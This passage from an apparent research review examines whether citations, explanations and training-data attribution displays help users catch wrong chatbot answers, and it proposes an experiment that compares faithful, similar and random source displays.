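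The fact-checking experiment does show that explanations can replace reading. When the AI gave only a verdict and a certainty score, 83 percent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent when it also gave an explanation in words. The reliance gap was nearly the same in all three groups, at 37 to 39 points. People seem to have read less without judging worse, perhaps because some explanations pointed out conflicts in the evidence.

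The researchers hid the sources' names so that participants' opinions of particular outlets wouldn't influence them. Many participants complained about this and looked for other clues. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, although anyone can put numbers in a false article. A display that quotes a training document without naming its author could also lead users to rely on such clues.

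In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of evidence. Their chatbot analyses records of what visitors do on a website, and each citation opens a panel that lists the steps behind a figure, such as which visitors the chatbot counted. In one of their experiments, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. One was that a site had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844.

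| Participants saw | Rating of correct claims | Rating of wrong claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claims alone | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| The computer code behind them | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citation panels | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The citation panels produced by far the largest difference, but they also marked every error in red. Participants were partly reading results from an automatic checker that made no mistakes in this experiment. A real checker would miss some errors and flag some correct claims, and the red marks might then mislead people.

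The results for code are a better test of what evidence can do by itself, because the code had no red marks. People who saw it gave the wrong claims much lower ratings than people who saw only the claims. The code was always on the screen, so nobody had to decide whether to open it. Many participants had little programming experience, but the output beside the code often contained the correct figure.

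Companies may be reluctant to offer a display that exposes errors so clearly. People who saw the citation panels rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for those who saw the code. The lower rating was more appropriate for a chatbot that got four claims in ten wrong, but a company that judges its design by customer satisfaction would probably prefer to show the code.

For ordinary answers, these results support putting a short quotation from the source next to the claim it concerns. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, eight young AI users asked for much the same thing, because an excerpt saves them from searching a whole page. All nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 placed references within the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one. But users have to suspect that something needs checking before they open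 a preview. Showing conflicting evidence unprompted would also reach people who suspect nothing.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. When a display changes people's decisions, it is often unclear which of the earlier steps it affected.

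Stated opinions and decisions can even move in opposite directions. In the Theta experiment, adding sources to a wrong answer without an explanation raised people's rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and made them more confident in their own final answer. Yet the share of people who accepted the wrong answer fell from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. If the researchers had only asked for opinions, they might have concluded that sources made errors more convincing. So the higher trust that Ding and colleagues found is compatible with better decisions, but it doesn't show that people made them.

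Source quality probably explains more. Kim and colleagues used pages that mostly contained the right information, so anyone who read them had a good chance of catching an error. The audits of AI search products found many citations that did not support their claims. Reading a cited page carefully helps little if it doesn't cover the disputed fact, and the link may still reassure users who don't check it carefully.

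What users do with sources also depends on the task. Few participants in the Theta experiment knew the answers, so they had reason to look them up. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment chose their own questions and had no reason to care whether an answer was wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, participants' only task was to assess the AI, and they had about half an hour. Someone who asks a chatbot when the Space Needle was built is probably more like the people who chose their own questions.

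Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have weak and mixed effects, while sources and visible contradictions more consistently reduce reliance on wrong answers. They think sources work by making answers easier to check. This would explain why an excerpt can help more than a link, and why a link to a long document may hardly help.

### From web pages to training documents

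Training documents could affect users quite differently from the pages in these experiments. When Theta was wrong, its sources tended to contradict it. A faithful display of training documents would often show users documents that seem to confirm a false claim, because the model learned the claim from them.

To catch the error, users would have to judge how reliable the document is, which is harder than noticing that a page gives a different date. The experiments above hardly tested that skill, because the researchers had chosen accurate pages, hidden the sources' names or shown only icons.

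Many users would also misunderstand the display. In the video-call study, one participant said a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source", and several others treated ChatGPT's supporting details as an account of how it had reached its answer. If people already think ordinary citations show what caused an answer, they would probably read a list of similar training documents the same way, even with a disclaimer beneath it.

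User research on training data attribution is scarce. *AI-tribution* (2026) studied it for music, with 26 participants and staged attribution results. Because the results were staged, the study can show how people react to seeing attribution, but not whether real attribution scores help them. Music also can't be right or wrong the way a date can, so there is no reliance gap to measure. The published evaluation of OLMoTrace did not test users' decisions either.

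By a rough estimate, any benefit would be modest. Chang and colleagues' retrieval results implied a gap of about 23 points for users who accept an answer only if one of ten training passages states it. If 26 percent of users followed that rule, the share who opened links in the Theta experiment, and everyone else accepted every answer, the overall gap would be about 6 points. Reading ten passages takes longer than opening one link, so the real share would probably be lower.

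### The missing experiment

Researchers have yet to compare how faithful, merely similar and random training sources affect the reliance gap. They would need answers with known causes, which they could get by training a small model on articles about invented people and places, as in the FakeWiki study, and making some of the articles contradict others. The model would then give some wrong answers with identifiable causes. Retraining it without particular documents would confirm which ones had shaped each answer.

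Participants would see the same answers with one of four displays:

| Display | What it contains | What a wrong answer's sources would tell the reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | The answer alone | Nothing |
| Faithful | Documents whose removal changes the answer | Usually that the answer is right |
| Similar | Documents on the same subject whose removal changes nothing | Often that the answer is wrong |
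| Random | Unrelated documents from the same corpus | Nothing |

All the source documents should have the same layout and heading, so that participants can distinguish them only by reading them. Participants should answer each question before seeing the AI's response. The researchers should record who opens the documents, and require one group to read them. If the display helped only that group, the documents would be informative, but people would not be opening them unless required to.

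Similar documents might well produce a larger gap than faithful ones would between acceptance of right and wrong answers, because they can contradict the model's answer. If so, a company that wanted to help readers catch errors would do better to search for good evidence than to trace what caused the answer. If random documents raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, the size of that increase would show how much of the effect comes from merely showing sources.

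The result would depend heavily on how reliable the false documents look. Faithful sources will seem very useful if false claims appear only in anonymous forum posts, but will hardly help if those claims appear equally often in articles that look professional. Researchers should deliberately vary how reliable the false documents look, or match it to the mix of documents behind real models' errors. They would also need to repeat the experiment with real facts, since people can't use what they already know to judge a claim about an invented town.

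The experiment would have to be large. If people accept about three-quarters of answers, detecting a five-point difference between two reliance gaps would take roughly 2,400 decisions about right answers and 2,400 about wrong ones for each display. About 1,200 people would be enough if each judged 16 answers, two right and two wrong with each of the four displays. But real models are usually right far more than half the time, and people may check less when errors are rare. At 90 percent accuracy, collecting 2,400 decisions about wrong answers would take 24,000 decisions for each display.
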